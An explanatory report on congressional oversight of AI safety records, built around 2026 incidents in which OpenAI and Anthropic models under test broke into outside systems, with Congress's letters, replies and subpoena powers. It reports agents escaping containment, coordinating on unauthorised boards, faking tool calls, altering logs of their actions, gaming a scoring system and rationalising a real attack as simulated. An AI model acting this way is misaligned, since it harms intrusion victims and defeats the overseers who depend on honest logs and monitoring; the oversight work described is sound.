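# How Congress obtains AI safety evaluation records from companies and federal agencies

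## The records, who holds them, and who in Congress can ask

The United States Congress uses oversight to check how its laws work in practice and to gather facts for new ones. This work is done mostly by committees, which are groups of House or Senate members who specialise in a subject. Committees usually examine federal agencies, but they investigate private companies too. The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook maintained by Congress's own research staff at the Congressional Research Service, focuses on the executive branch but says its lessons generally hold for private firms.

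In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies gave public accounts of what had happened, but Congress did not have the logs and internal messages behind them. In September, ten House members from both parties told House leaders that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. To get the underlying records, Congress first needs to know which ones exist.

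### What the records contain

A system card, the report a developer issues with a new model, summarises the developer's tests and gives scores. After an incident, a company may also post a timeline on its blog. In both cases the company chooses what to include. The underlying material consists of evaluation records, training logs and incident files.

An evaluation record contains the documents and data from a test of a model, including the task, settings, scores, testers' conclusions and transcripts. Transcripts are step-by-step records of single runs that show the model's outputs, its actions and sometimes its written reasoning. In an August 10 letter to Anthropic, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and some 20 colleagues requested records of three break-ins by the company's models (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Anthropic had blamed the break-ins on a faulty test setup and ruled out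 a failure of the models' alignment, saying the models wrongly believed their internet access was simulated. The members asked for the task prompt, scoring incentives and reasoning traces from each incident, including any reasoning about concealment or avoiding shutdown. With those records, a committee could look for the point at which a model had reason to think its target was real and see what it did next, instead of relying on the company's interpretation in a blog post.

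Transcripts also let an outsider count how often something happened. After the OpenAI incident, two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed transcripts of the company's agents (models that act on their own over many steps). MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports their findings that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised message board, and that in about 7% of the transcripts examined, an agent had successfully faked a tool call, the entry that records a model's use of a piece of software. The reviewers described the faking as small in scale. Nobody could have worked out the 7% figure from a summary, but the faked entries are also a reason to treat transcripts with some care.

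A training log is the record that builds up while a model learns. It includes the settings, the data in use, the scores that reward or penalise the model's answers, and any alerts. If a released model is found to disguise its failures on coding tasks, the system card may give how often it does this. The log could show when in training the behaviour appeared, whether the scoring was rewarding it at the time, and whether alerts gave staff warning before release. Members of Congress have barely sought this material. Only two of Casar's 17 numbered questions to Anthropic touch on training, and he does not request a log in either. In one he asks whether any unauthorised actions by the company's internal models happened during training, evaluation or everyday use. In the other he asks whether the models in the incidents had the same safety training as public ones.

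An incident file contains a company's records of one safety or security event, including alerts, a timeline, internal messages, analysis and the notices it sent out. Casar came close to requesting one in his opening question to Anthropic. He asked when each test began, when the model got into the other company's systems, when Anthropic found out, when it stopped the model and when it first contacted the victims. He also asked whether Anthropic found out only because it reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest of the three break-ins dates from April 2026, and Anthropic announced them all on July 30. Alerts and internal messages would help show what anyone at the company had noticed in May or June, which a public post can leave out even if it gives both dates.

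### Who holds them

The developer holds the most records and is probably the only holder of training logs. Evaluation records and incident files are spread among more holders because tests and break-ins both involve outsiders.

Anthropic's three incidents began in test environments connected with Irregular, a contractor that runs cybersecurity evaluations. Casar asked about Irregular's logging and monitoring, which matter because a contractor's network logs can show what left the test environment without relying on the developer. Third-party evaluators such as METR hold their own notes and whatever the developer let them keep. The UK's AI Security Institute has records of its own tests, in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model targeted real people and organisations. A committee can ask the institute for help but has no practical way to compel it, because it is part of a foreign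 government.

Companies affected by an incident also observe it, sometimes before the AI developer does. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, announced on July 16 that an intruder had entered its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the agent was its own, according to the companion letter to OpenAI from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). Hugging Face's server logs would therefore help check any timeline that OpenAI supplies.

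Government agencies also hold some records. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models, and Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary federal review of the most advanced models before release. Five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter in August pressing it on how that review works (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency may have reports of software flaws that models discovered during tests. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents under a state law in force since January 2026, and state attorneys general can collect company documents in their own investigations.

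### Who can ask, and who can compel

Any member of Congress can write to a company, but the company can answer only in part or ignore the letter without legal penalty. Justice Department lawyers, writing about requests to federal agencies, concluded that individual members, including ranking members (the senior minority member on each committee), have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee delegates it. The department has an interest in that conclusion, but the practical result is the same for private companies, since neither an ordinary member nor a ranking member can issue a subpoena alone.

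In the summer of 2026, 19 House Democrats, then in the minority, asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange hearings with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, his spokesman had not responded to requests for comment, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) carries a headline stating that only Johnson could make the hearings happen. This is a slight overstatement, because any committee chair with jurisdiction could also have called the two executives, though all the chairs were Republicans.

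A subpoena is a legally binding order to hand over documents or to testify. House and Senate rules let committees issue subpoenas, and each committee decides how much of that power to give its chair. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) compares the rules of every committee for 2025 and 2026. Most House chairs can issue subpoenas alone, often after telling or consulting the ranking member, who cannot stop them. Most Senate chairs need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. Since the majority party normally has more seats on each committee, a Senate ranking member who objects can usually do little more than delay the subpoena and force a recorded vote.

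In 2025, Senate Republicans let the chair of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee issue subpoenas alone, a change that lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law called a major expansion of investigatory power. Ted Cruz, the chair of Senate Commerce, sought the same authority, and the disagreement probably explains why his committee adopted its rules late, according to the law firm Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). Cruz did not get that authority, and the Commerce rule in the Congressional Research Service survey still requires the ranking member's approval, though a failure to respond within 72 hours, excluding weekends, counts as consent.

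The minority can obtain a subpoena if it wins enough votes from the majority. A committee that has given its chair subpoena power can still vote to issue a subpoena itself. In July 2025 a House Oversight subcommittee did this on a motion from Summer Lee, a Democrat, when three Republicans joined Democrats in voting to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. A statute also lets seven members of House Oversight, or five of Senate Homeland Security, require information from an executive agency, but not from a private company.

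An inquiry usually moves from easier steps to harder ones, though committees in a hurry skip some. First, a member or chair sends a letter with questions and a deadline. The company's lawyers then negotiate with staff over scope, and the company may offer a briefing, in which its people talk through events and hand over little or nothing. Next, the company may voluntarily produce documents, and witnesses may sit for transcribed interviews, in which they answer questions on the record. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that three House committees set a transcribed interview with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, for December 1, 2026. If these steps yield too little, the chair can subpoena documents or order a deposition, which is testimony under oath outside a hearing. House rules let staff conduct depositions.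 A company that still refuses risks a contempt vote or a lawsuit, and in the House only the full chamber can authorise enforcement.

### What changes on January 3, 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. By December 1 they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The 120th Congress convenes on January 3, when the House will vote on a Speaker. House Democrats have nominated Hakeem Jeffries by 251 votes to 11 (WGCU, *Democrats formally nominate Hakeem Jeffries for speaker of the House*, 2026).

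No committee chair is official yet. In the House, the Democratic caucus votes on names from its steering committee, and the full chamber then confirms them (The Rio Times, *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026). Most of the likely chairs are known, though. The table lists them with the subpoena rules their committees used in 2025 and 2026. New committees may change these rules but tend to keep them.

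| Committee | Likely chair | Who could issue a subpoena, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| House Oversight | Robert Garcia | Chair alone |
| House Judiciary | Jamie Raskin | Chair, after consulting the ranking member at least a day ahead |
| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone, now ranking member | Chair, after notice, with 72 hours' consultation where practicable |
| House Science | Zoe Lofgren is seeking the post | Chair, after notice, with 24 hours' consultation where practicable |
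| House Intelligence | Jim Himes | Chair, after consulting the ranking member |
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell | Chair, unless the ranking member objects within 72 hours; a committee vote can override the objection |
| Senate Homeland Security | Maggie Hassan | Chair alone, normally after 72 hours' notice |
| Senate Judiciary | Sheldon Whitehouse | Chair with the ranking member's agreement, or a committee vote |

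*Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (National Law Review, 2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes a duty to consult the ranking member on House Oversight, but the text in the Congressional Research Service survey contains no such duty. The firm thinks the duty imposes little real limit. Casar and at least three other members who signed his letter to Anthropic sit on this committee. From January they can take their unanswered questions to a chair of their own party.

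It is harder to say how much of this power will go towards obtaining AI safety records. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) reports that House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, and that Cantwell has published a framework that includes independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. There were also many election-night posts about investigations. Garcia's said "Lawyer up" but was not addressed to anyone in AI, and Senator Ed Markey said Washington would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". Hiring is better evidence of intent than these posts, and Hassan has advertised for investigators and for an adviser on AI security and safety, according to the National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional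 Investigations in 2027* (2026).

Other business will compete for staff and hearing time. K&L Gates expects Garcia to put corruption and the cost of living first. The latest entries in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of lawmakers' plans, from late November, are about Nvidia and chip exports to China. It is also unclear which committee would lead on AI. In October Jeffries declined to rule out a select committee, a temporary panel for one subject, and Lau and colleagues cite reports that incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. The panel's subpoena power would depend on the resolution that created it. The select committee on climate that the House set up in 2019 could only recommend subpoenas to the standing committees.

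House subpoenas also expire when a Congress ends. The whole House is elected every two years, and each new House is legally a separate body that adopts its own rules, including those that give its chairs subpoena power. In 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to expedite a case over subpoenas to White House aides, noting that the House would cease to exist as a legal entity in January and that its subpoenas would expire. House Oversight later had to reissue its 2019 subpoena to Mazars, Donald Trump's accountants, in February 2021 because the case was still in court when the new House took over. Any subpoena that a Republican House chair has served on an AI developer therefore ends on January 3 unless a Democratic successor reissues it, and one that Democrats serve in early 2027 will last two years at most, so a company willing to litigate can plan around the expiry date.

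The Senate treats itself as a continuing body because only a third of its members face election at a time, and lawyers generally assume that its subpoenas remain in force from one Congress to the next. But control still changes hands, and Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who in September began investigating the OpenAI incident, will be in the minority. He will need Democratic votes or a Democratic chair to compel anything.

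Until January the incoming chairs can only write letters, including requests to preserve documents. The National Law Review's *‘Lawyer Up’ and Save Your Texts* (2026) explains that a company that destroys relevant records after such a request, or lets a routine deletion schedule do so, risks being accused of obstructing a congressional investigation, which can be a crime. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the first subpoenas early in 2027, once committees have organised and adopted their rules (*What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027*, 2026).

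## Asking a company without compulsion: the 2026 letters to OpenAI and Anthropic

As far as the public record shows, every congressional request to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins has come by letter, and the companies were free to ignore all of them. Both replied to the detailed letters Casar sent in August, but neither released the logs he wanted.

### How a request letter works

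A request letter can ask questions, request documents, or do both. The choice matters because a company's lawyers answer questions after the event, when they know the outcome, while a document request asks for what staff wrote at the time. Committee lawyers often ask for "documents sufficient to show" a fact, which lets the company pick a few documents that establish it instead of searching for everything on the subject.

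Long document lists usually go in an annex, as they did when Sen. Hawley wrote to OpenAI and other technology companies about chatbots and children in September 2025. He also told the companies they could negotiate a confidentiality agreement with his staff for anything proprietary, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Sen. Hawley's office, 2025).

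The letters set short deadlines. Casar gave the companies 14 days in August, and Hawley gave OpenAI about three weeks in September. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026), written for lawyers who handle electronic records, describes what a company must do within two weeks if it takes a large request seriously: find the people who hold the records, collect the files, review them and decide which are legally privileged. A deadline mainly sets the date after which members can complain in public.

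Many letters also include a preservation request. Fifteen state attorneys general sent one to OpenAI in early August, covering all materials "relating in any way" to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Casar's August letters contain no such request, which is strange because it takes one sentence to write and chat messages are easy to lose.

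Companies probably answer mainly to avoid something worse, such as a subpoena. In October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify before the New York City Council only after the council threatened to subpoena them, its speaker, Julie Menin, said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not appear even after a subpoena. A partial answer to a letter can also make a subpoena harder to justify, because the company can say it is cooperating. Companies also answer because they want things from Congress. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* points out that OpenAI was asking for mandatory national safety rules in the same week that Hawley opened his investigation. Silence would have been hard to reconcile with that request.

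A company that lies in a voluntary reply to a committee or subcommittee chair can commit a crime, because the federal statute on false statements covers investigations that a committee or subcommittee has authorised. Replies to members acting on their own probably fall outside the statute. Even a truthful reply could help someone suing the company, so its lawyers have good reason to keep the answers short. Casar's office posted both companies' replies online, where anyone suing them can read them, and a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on September 29, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

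### What the companies disclosed in July

According to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, entered Hugging Face's systems and taken test answers from a database there. OpenAI later added that the models had also got into accounts on four other services, and that it had found no wider effects there.

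The news led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. On July 30 it announced that it had examined 141,006 runs and found three break-ins by Claude models. No regulator had caught any of them. In one, a model published a harmful software package that ended up on 15 real systems. In another, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before compromising one company's application. Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*.

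### The briefing request and the August letters

The first request came on July 31 from the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity. Its Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing on the Hugging Face incident. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), contains no numbered questions, document requests or deadline. The accompanying announcement, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, gives the timing only as "as soon as possible".

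This was the only letter to OpenAI that summer with both parties and a subcommittee behind it. Yet neither the subcommittee nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether the briefing took place. If it did, staff may have had only their own notes to compare with what OpenAI published later.

Casar's letters followed on August 10. The letter to OpenAI had 29 signers and 23 numbered questions, and the letter to Anthropic had 22 signers and 17 numbered questions. Both set a deadline of August 24. All the signers were Democrats writing as individual members. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta the same day, but he asked them to pause development and did not request records.

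Many of the members' questions to OpenAI are good. In the letter, which Rep. Casar's office (2026) published, they asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities. They wanted to know the level, the date, the person responsible and whether the required safeguards were in place before the evaluation began. They also wrote that in February 2026 OpenAI had released a model without certain safeguards against misalignment, although it rated the model high risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's reason, according to the letter, was that the model could not work independently for long. The members argued that OpenAI's models had now clearly shown such independence, and they asked how the company would comply with its framework. This question is hard to answer with general statements about safety because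 it concerns a specific decision and the reason OpenAI gave for it.

The requests for records were weaker. The members asked both companies to "publicly release the logs", which is a much bigger request than asking for them to be given to Congress confidentially. Logs of a break-in can contain victims' data or details of software flaws that others have yet to fix. A company could have sound reasons not to publish them and still be able to show them to congressional staff privately, but the letters did not include that option.

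The wording on transcripts had another gap. The members asked OpenAI for the model's reasoning traces (the written reasoning that a transcript may contain) "or" a detailed description of what the traces showed. OpenAI could therefore meet that part of the request by describing the traces, without handing over any transcripts.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late and without the logs. (The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the letter September 2, but Casar's correspondence gives August 31.) The company told the members that its engineers were working on systems that could automatically shut down a model when it seriously misbehaved. For now, automated alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

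For much of the rest, OpenAI referred the members to material that it or others had already made public. In his September 2 follow-up, Casar (2026) lists a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, an August 26 blog post, assessments by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar called the response insufficient, set out nine matters that OpenAI had left unanswered, and gave the company until September 15 to address them.

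The public material was detailed. OpenAI's August 26 report gave a dated timeline, which The Next Web summarises. The first entry on the agents' unauthorised message board appeared on May 12, and the models gained internet access on May 26. They found and used Hugging Face credentials between July 10 and 12. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on July 19 and connected it to the Hugging Face breach the next day. The report also included the damaging admission that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and the internet without permission in late May and had not understood what it meant. Casar based several of his sharpest criticisms on facts in the published reports, including that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and again on July 5.

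The table sorts 13 of the 23 questions. Casar's follow-up is the source for what was missing, and published accounts of the August 26 report are the main source for what OpenAI had disclosed by early September. Casar's office posted the reply itself with *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), so readers can check the sorting against it.

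| Question | Result | What was public | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timeline | Partly answered | Dates from May 12 to July 20 | What data and credentials the models kept, and where these went |
| 2. Models involved | Partly answered | An internal research model was the main actor, joined by others | Details of that model, which Hawley says OpenAI redacted |
| 4. Number of times models reached the internet without permission | Unanswered | A footnote acknowledging earlier activity in May and June | Any count |
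| 5. When OpenAI could have stopped the incident | Partly answered | The late-May sighting and two later security flags | Why the evaluations went on, and who approved that |
| 7. Prevention | Partly answered | Work on monitoring and shutdown | Commitments on recurrence and on self-improving AI |
| 8. Monitoring | Partly answered | Agents tried to alter records of their actions | Reported cases of disconnected monitoring |
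| 10. When OpenAI learned its models could get round test barriers | Answered | Late May | – |
| 11. Preparedness Framework classification | Unanswered | – | Level, date, person responsible and safeguards |
| 12. The models' objective | Partly answered | The attack grew out of efforts to fool the scoring system | The text of the task prompt and the scoring incentives |
| 13. Unauthorised actions by internal models in the past year | Unanswered | – | The number, and how many OpenAI disclosed to anyone |
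| 18. Other incidents | Unanswered | – | Whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action, and on what basis |
| 19. Pause in training | Answered | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, on its frontier models | – |
| 21. Reporting rules | Partly answered | Staff did not escalate the late-May sighting | Whether OpenAI told law enforcement or any agency |

In total, two questions are answered, seven are partly answered and four are unanswered. Even the answer to question 10 is OpenAI's own account. An employee told *Time* that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while", which suggests the true date could be earlier.

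It is unclear whether OpenAI answered the other ten questions. They concern other internal uses of the models (3), warnings beforehand (6), whether OpenAI knew that the model could move between servers (9), its safety training and tools (14), notes that models left for later models (15), undisclosed software flaws (16), accounts accessed in other evaluations (17), links to forthcoming models (20), compliance with the Preparedness Framework (22) and what OpenAI still did not know (23). Casar's list of unanswered questions includes none of the ten, but he introduced it with the words "These include", so it may be incomplete. Press accounts of the August 26 report do not show whether the ten were answered.

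OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face break-in, which was already widely known. But it left other questions unanswered. It gave no figures on how often similar incidents had happened and did not explain how it had applied its own safety policy. Those answers would have helped Congress most in deciding whether the break-in was a freak event.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic met the August 24 deadline but also withheld the logs. In a second letter dated September 2, Casar (2026) told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had failed to fully answer most of the 17 questions. He put most weight on how often an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits in the past year, a question that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had answered. Anthropic had said that one of its Claude models tried and failed to obtain real money, and Casar also asked how close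 it had come.

Anthropic said in its reply that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and that it began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. This mostly answers the members' question about whether Anthropic found out only because of OpenAI. Casar concluded that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

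Anthropic attributed the models' behaviour to a faulty test setup. That explanation depends on the models having believed that their internet access was simulated. The members challenged it in question 16 of the August letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, citing Anthropic's own paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what is driving its behaviour. If that is right, a transcript in which a model writes that its environment is fake is weak evidence that it believed so. The members asked whether Anthropic had tested for that belief in any other way, such as by examining the model's internal activity or rerunning the test under different conditions.

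Anthropic answered that it had run follow-up experiments, some repeating the runs and others testing what the models believed, but it gave very little information about the results. It also disclosed that one model, Mythos 5, had recognised that publishing its software package would be a real attack if the environment were real, and had then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic could cite this in support of its account, since the model did end up with the false belief. Casar read it as the behaviour of a model that reasons its way past a correct conclusion, which is much more worrying than being misinformed. The experimental results Anthropic had might help to show which reading is better.

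Casar gave Anthropic the same September 15 deadline and asked new questions, including whether it would publish a report "of comparable depth" to OpenAI's, with a complete timeline and the full findings of a review that METR was to carry out. He was using OpenAI's report as a standard for Anthropic on the same day he called OpenAI's response insufficient. Both positions are reasonable, since by September OpenAI had probably put more on the record than Anthropic had, but not the underlying logs.

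No further reply from either company appears to have become public after the September 15 deadline.

### The Senate letters and the September 30 hearing

Two senators wrote to OpenAI on September 9. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked seven questions and wanted answers by September 24. He was responding partly to outside researchers' discovery of nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal (2026) asked for lists of every website the agents had used to coordinate and every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. He also asked what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had recommended, and requested copies of any recommendations the company had rejected or not carried out. Those copies would be existing internal records that could show whether anyone had proposed a safeguard before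 the incident.

Blumenthal spoke at a Senate hearing on the subject six days after his deadline, and press reports of that hearing don't mention a reply to him.

The other letter came from Hawley, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. He announced an investigation and asked 16 questions, with answers due on October 1 (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop: OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). His requests went further than Casar's. MeriTalk (2026) lists internal policies, training materials, source code, logs, communications, incident records and OpenAI's agreements with its outside reviewers. Those agreements matter because Hawley believed OpenAI had restricted what the reviewers could see. According to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, he wrote in his letter that they had "limited visibility" into what led up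 to the attack and what followed.

OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans defended the company the next day, telling the Associated Press, "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report on what happened" (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). He added that the report covered what the company had learned and how it was strengthening its security. He was also responding to Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, who had asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models.

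This defence has some merit. OpenAI had no legal duty to Congress to publish a timeline, and the one it published made the company look bad. But a company's report on itself can be detailed and still omit a lot. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details about the main model in the attack. The German website is stronger evidence of omissions, because outsiders found it and made it public after OpenAI's report came out. According to The Next Web, researchers then said that the agents had used at least ten more undisclosed sites. OpenAI may not have known about all of these, in which case its investigation was less extensive than Evans suggested. If it did know, its report was less complete.

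Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 30, one day before OpenAI's documents were due, so senators could not question anyone about a full production. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave much of the detail about the incident instead. Liu reported that Painter told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, that about 700 of them had helped compromise Hugging Face, and that agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating on the tests. The other witnesses came from the AI Futures Project, Georgetown University's law school, the industrial security firm Dragos and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

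The hearing informed senators about the risks but did little to obtain records. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public. Painter urged companies and the government to share more about incidents, and several senators agreed, but the session ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Hawley spent much of the hearing on legislation that would make AI companies liable for harm their agents cause, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes.

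Five days later, OpenAI and Anthropic sent senior staff to testify under oath at the New York City Council hearing. The council had threatened a subpoena, whereas the Senate subcommittee had only invited OpenAI and did not get a sworn witness from the company. The witnesses gave the council limited information, and Menin grew frustrated with their indirect answers, calling some of them "troubling at best".

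Since October 1, no reply to Hawley, handover of documents or subpoena from his subcommittee has become public. OpenAI may have shared material privately, as companies often do, but Hawley has not said so. Later in October, the Federal Trade Commission served OpenAI and Anthropic with binding demands for documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

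### A letter with a committee behind it

The best example of how to ask for evaluation records is a request sent to DoorDash, the food delivery company. In July 2026 DoorDash said publicly that it was using Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to help review its software code. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. DoorDash said it had tested the new arrangement on DashBench, its internal coding benchmark, and found that it performed better than the previous arrangement at lower cost.

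On July 31 two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of House Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, asked DoorDash for the records behind that claim. Their letter makes seven categories of requests (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026). They wanted documents sufficient to describe DashBench's method, test sets, scoring criteria, validation procedures and results, along with any analysis of whether test answers had leaked into the model's training data. They also wanted the results of security testing. For each kind of test DoorDash had not run, they asked the company to say whether it had considered the test irrelevant, relied on someone else's work, accepted the risk or dealt with it another way.

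That last request is clever because a committee that receives only the tests a company has done may never notice the ones it skipped. Asking for a reason for each missing test exposes the gaps, and the same clause would work just as well in a letter to an AI developer.

The chairmen also asked for risk assessments, decision memoranda and internal communications about choosing and continuing to use the model. They told DoorDash to preserve its records, cited the House rules that gave them jurisdiction and provided phone numbers for staff who could discuss the scope. The documents were due on August 14, and the chairmen asked for an in-person briefing by August 21 from company staff responsible for areas including model evaluation, software security and legal review. This was a better approach than the briefing request to OpenAI because committee staff would have had a week with the documents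 before meeting the people who could explain them.

Compliance with the letter was still voluntary, though a letter from a House chair carries the threat of a subpoena. DoorDash said it would engage with the committees. ComplexDiscovery reported that as of August 17, three days after the document deadline, neither the company nor the committees had said publicly whether DoorDash had provided any documents.

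The same investigation had begun in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. Those letters also set deadlines of two weeks for documents and three for a briefing. By the end of July, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) described "productive discussions" with both companies but did not mention documents. There is therefore no public proof that letters with committee backing obtained more records than Casar's did. They may well have, since companies usually prefer to produce documents quietly and committees have little reason to announce every batch. The DoorDash letter shows that congressional staff know how to write a precise request for evaluation records, and that the August letters to OpenAI and Anthropic could have been much more precise.

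### Signs of a weak voluntary production

When a reply consists largely of links to public posts, the posts may contain real answers, as OpenAI's did, but the company wrote them for a general audience and chose their scope before it had to answer the members' questions. The simplest check is to go through the request item by item and mark those for which the company supplied information that was not already public. Unmarked items go into the next letter, ideally with their original question numbers so that the company cannot answer a slightly different question.

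Narrowed dates are harder to spot, because an answer about a short period can look complete. OpenAI referred members to the METR and Redwood review, which mainly covered activity from July 7 to July 13, although the agents had been using message boards since May and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after July 13. A review of many runs can look complete too. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, but Casar had to ask which period, models and types of evaluation they covered. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell whether it reviewed nearly all of its relevant runs or only a small part of them.

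Companies also tend to offer descriptions instead of documents. Casar complained that OpenAI's report and the METR and Redwood review both describe the task prompt and scoring incentives given to the models without reproducing them. A description leaves out whatever its writer thought unimportant, and a few words in a prompt can determine whether a model was disobeying an instruction or following a badly written one. Anthropic similarly mentioned experiments without giving their results, so Congress knows that relevant evidence exists, but only the company can interpret it.

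Better-drafted questions can prevent some of these problems. In August the members asked Anthropic whether anyone had warned it that such an incident might happen, and got no answer. On September 2 Casar asked more specifically whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, its testing contractor, had seen unexpected outbound network traffic before July 23, whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic could still decline to reply. But if it says the logs exist, a committee can request them specifically, and if it says nobody kept them, Congress has learned something about how the tests were run.

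## Compelling a company by subpoena

No congressional committee has publicly subpoenaed OpenAI or Anthropic for safety records. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed OpenAI in November 2025, but for its communications with foreign governments about online speech. A committee would have broad legal power to demand test transcripts or training logs. Making a company comply is harder, because the committee needs the support of its full chamber and then help from the Justice Department or a court.

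### Where the power comes from

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court derived the power to conduct them from Congress's need for facts when it writes laws. The Court's leading decision on private citizens is *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee was investigating why Harry Daugherty, a former attorney general, had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome oil scandal and other cases. It subpoenaed his brother Mally, an Ohio banker. Mally ignored the subpoena, and the Senate had him arrested. The Court upheld the arrest because it presumed that the Senate wanted the information for legislation, although the senators had not said so when they authorised the inquiry.

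*Watkins v. United States* (1957) set limits on congressional investigations. John Watkins, a union organiser, told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own dealings with Communists but refused to name people he believed had left the movement. The Court overturned his conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of the inquiry. It also held that Congress may not expose people's private affairs just for the sake of exposure, or act as a prosecutor or a court.

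A company that thinks a subpoena breaks these rules usually can't sue to stop it. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an antiwar group sued to block a Senate subcommittee's subpoena to its bank for the group's records. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects legislative work from lawsuits, barred the case. A company that objects to a subpoena therefore normally refuses to comply, then defends itself if Congress tries to punish it or enforce the subpoena. Even so, the subcommittee went without the bank records for five years while the group's suit went through the courts.

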